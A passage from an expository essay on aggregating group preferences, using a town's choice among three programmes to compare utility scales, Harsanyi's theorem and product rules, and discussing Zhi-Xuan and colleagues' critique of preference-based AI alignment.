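The first three rules select A, and the last selects B, for every distribution that fits the first choices. Only the average-utility result depends on how the analyst fills in the missing information, and a different starting distribution can reverse it. An analyst who cannot defend a particular starting distribution can still defend a majority vote, or a concern for the worst-off, on ethical grounds.

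### Putting everyone on one scale

Average utility also requires a common scale. Neslo and Cooke base it on a good consequence g and a bad one b, and call a group "orientable" if everyone in it prefers g to b. In the town, g scores 1 on both attributes and b scores 0 on both.

Cooke's earlier paper required less and fixed any two alternatives at 0 and 1 for everybody. This fails if people disagree about which of the two is better. For example, setting C to 0 and A to 1 would reverse the preferences of people who prefer C to A. Agreement that g is better than b solves this problem, but some people can still care more about the difference than others.

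The town's decision changes if the gap between g and b matters just 9% more to A's supporters than to everyone else. Their total gain from A then rises from 12 to 13.1, which gives A the higher average utility.

The analyst could instead set each resident's favourite of the three programmes to 1 and their least favourite to 0. Both scales preserve every resident's ranking, but with the same weight distribution, the averages become 0.63 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.33 for C, so B's lead over A grows from 0.01 to 0.10. The new scale gives everyone the same range over the available programmes, but adding or removing a programme can change the scale.

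The best-known argument for adding up utilities is the economist John Harsanyi's, summarised in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the individuals and the planner all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the planner prefers one option to another whenever all the individuals do. Then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

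The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of becoming any member of the group would want to maximise average utility. But equal weights have a definite meaning only after everyone's utilities are in the same unit, and critics dispute that step.

One way to avoid comparing people's units is to multiply their utilities instead of adding them, as bargaining theory does. Doubling one person's utilities then doubles the product for every option, so the order doesn't change. In the uniform-start solution, the geometric mean of residents' utilities is 0.46 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.28 for C, so B wins clearly. This rule still needs an agreed zero, such as having no programme, and it gives great influence to anyone whose utility is close to that zero.

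A more modest response is that people routinely make rough comparisons of how much things matter to different individuals. On this view, the analyst should trust an average only if its result holds under every plausible rescaling. The comparison between A and B in the town would fail this test.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the goal of satisfying preferences, whether one person's or a group's. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often only when asked. A ranking does not record those reasons. Some values also may not be comparable. A resident may have no settled rate of exchange between health and money, but the linear model will assign one anyway.

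People's preferences also change. They adapt to what is available, including under oppressive conditions, and an AI system that serves someone's current preferences could influence what that person wants next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no way to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count without appealing to something other than preferences.

One objection to aggregating stakeholders' answers is that the answers may not measure what the analyst wants to add up. If users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, this is evidence about their enjoyment, but they might still think, all things considered, that it should not write them.

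Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the target should be what people would want if they were better informed. That would help a resident who ignored savings only because the figures were in an appendix. Defenders can also let a person's utility depend on other people's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept both as partial solutions. But better information doesn't settle what to do when someone's values themselves change, and we can't tell which social influences are harmful just by including them in a person's utility.

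The question the panel answered also matters. The disease experts judged severity and the food experts judged safety, so their weights describe how they apply a standard rather than what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about language models, whose annotators mostly judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful. The methods recover weights from such judgments in the same way, so this criticism mainly concerns how analysts later use the weights.

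Negotiated standards do not remove disagreement either. Residents who split 60 to 10 to 30 over the programmes could split the same way over the standard for choosing one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer agreement to aggregation partly because a majority can impose harmful or unjust outcomes on everyone else. Programme B is an obvious candidate for agreement because no resident ranks it last, but the 60 who prefer A would have to accept less than they could win in a vote.
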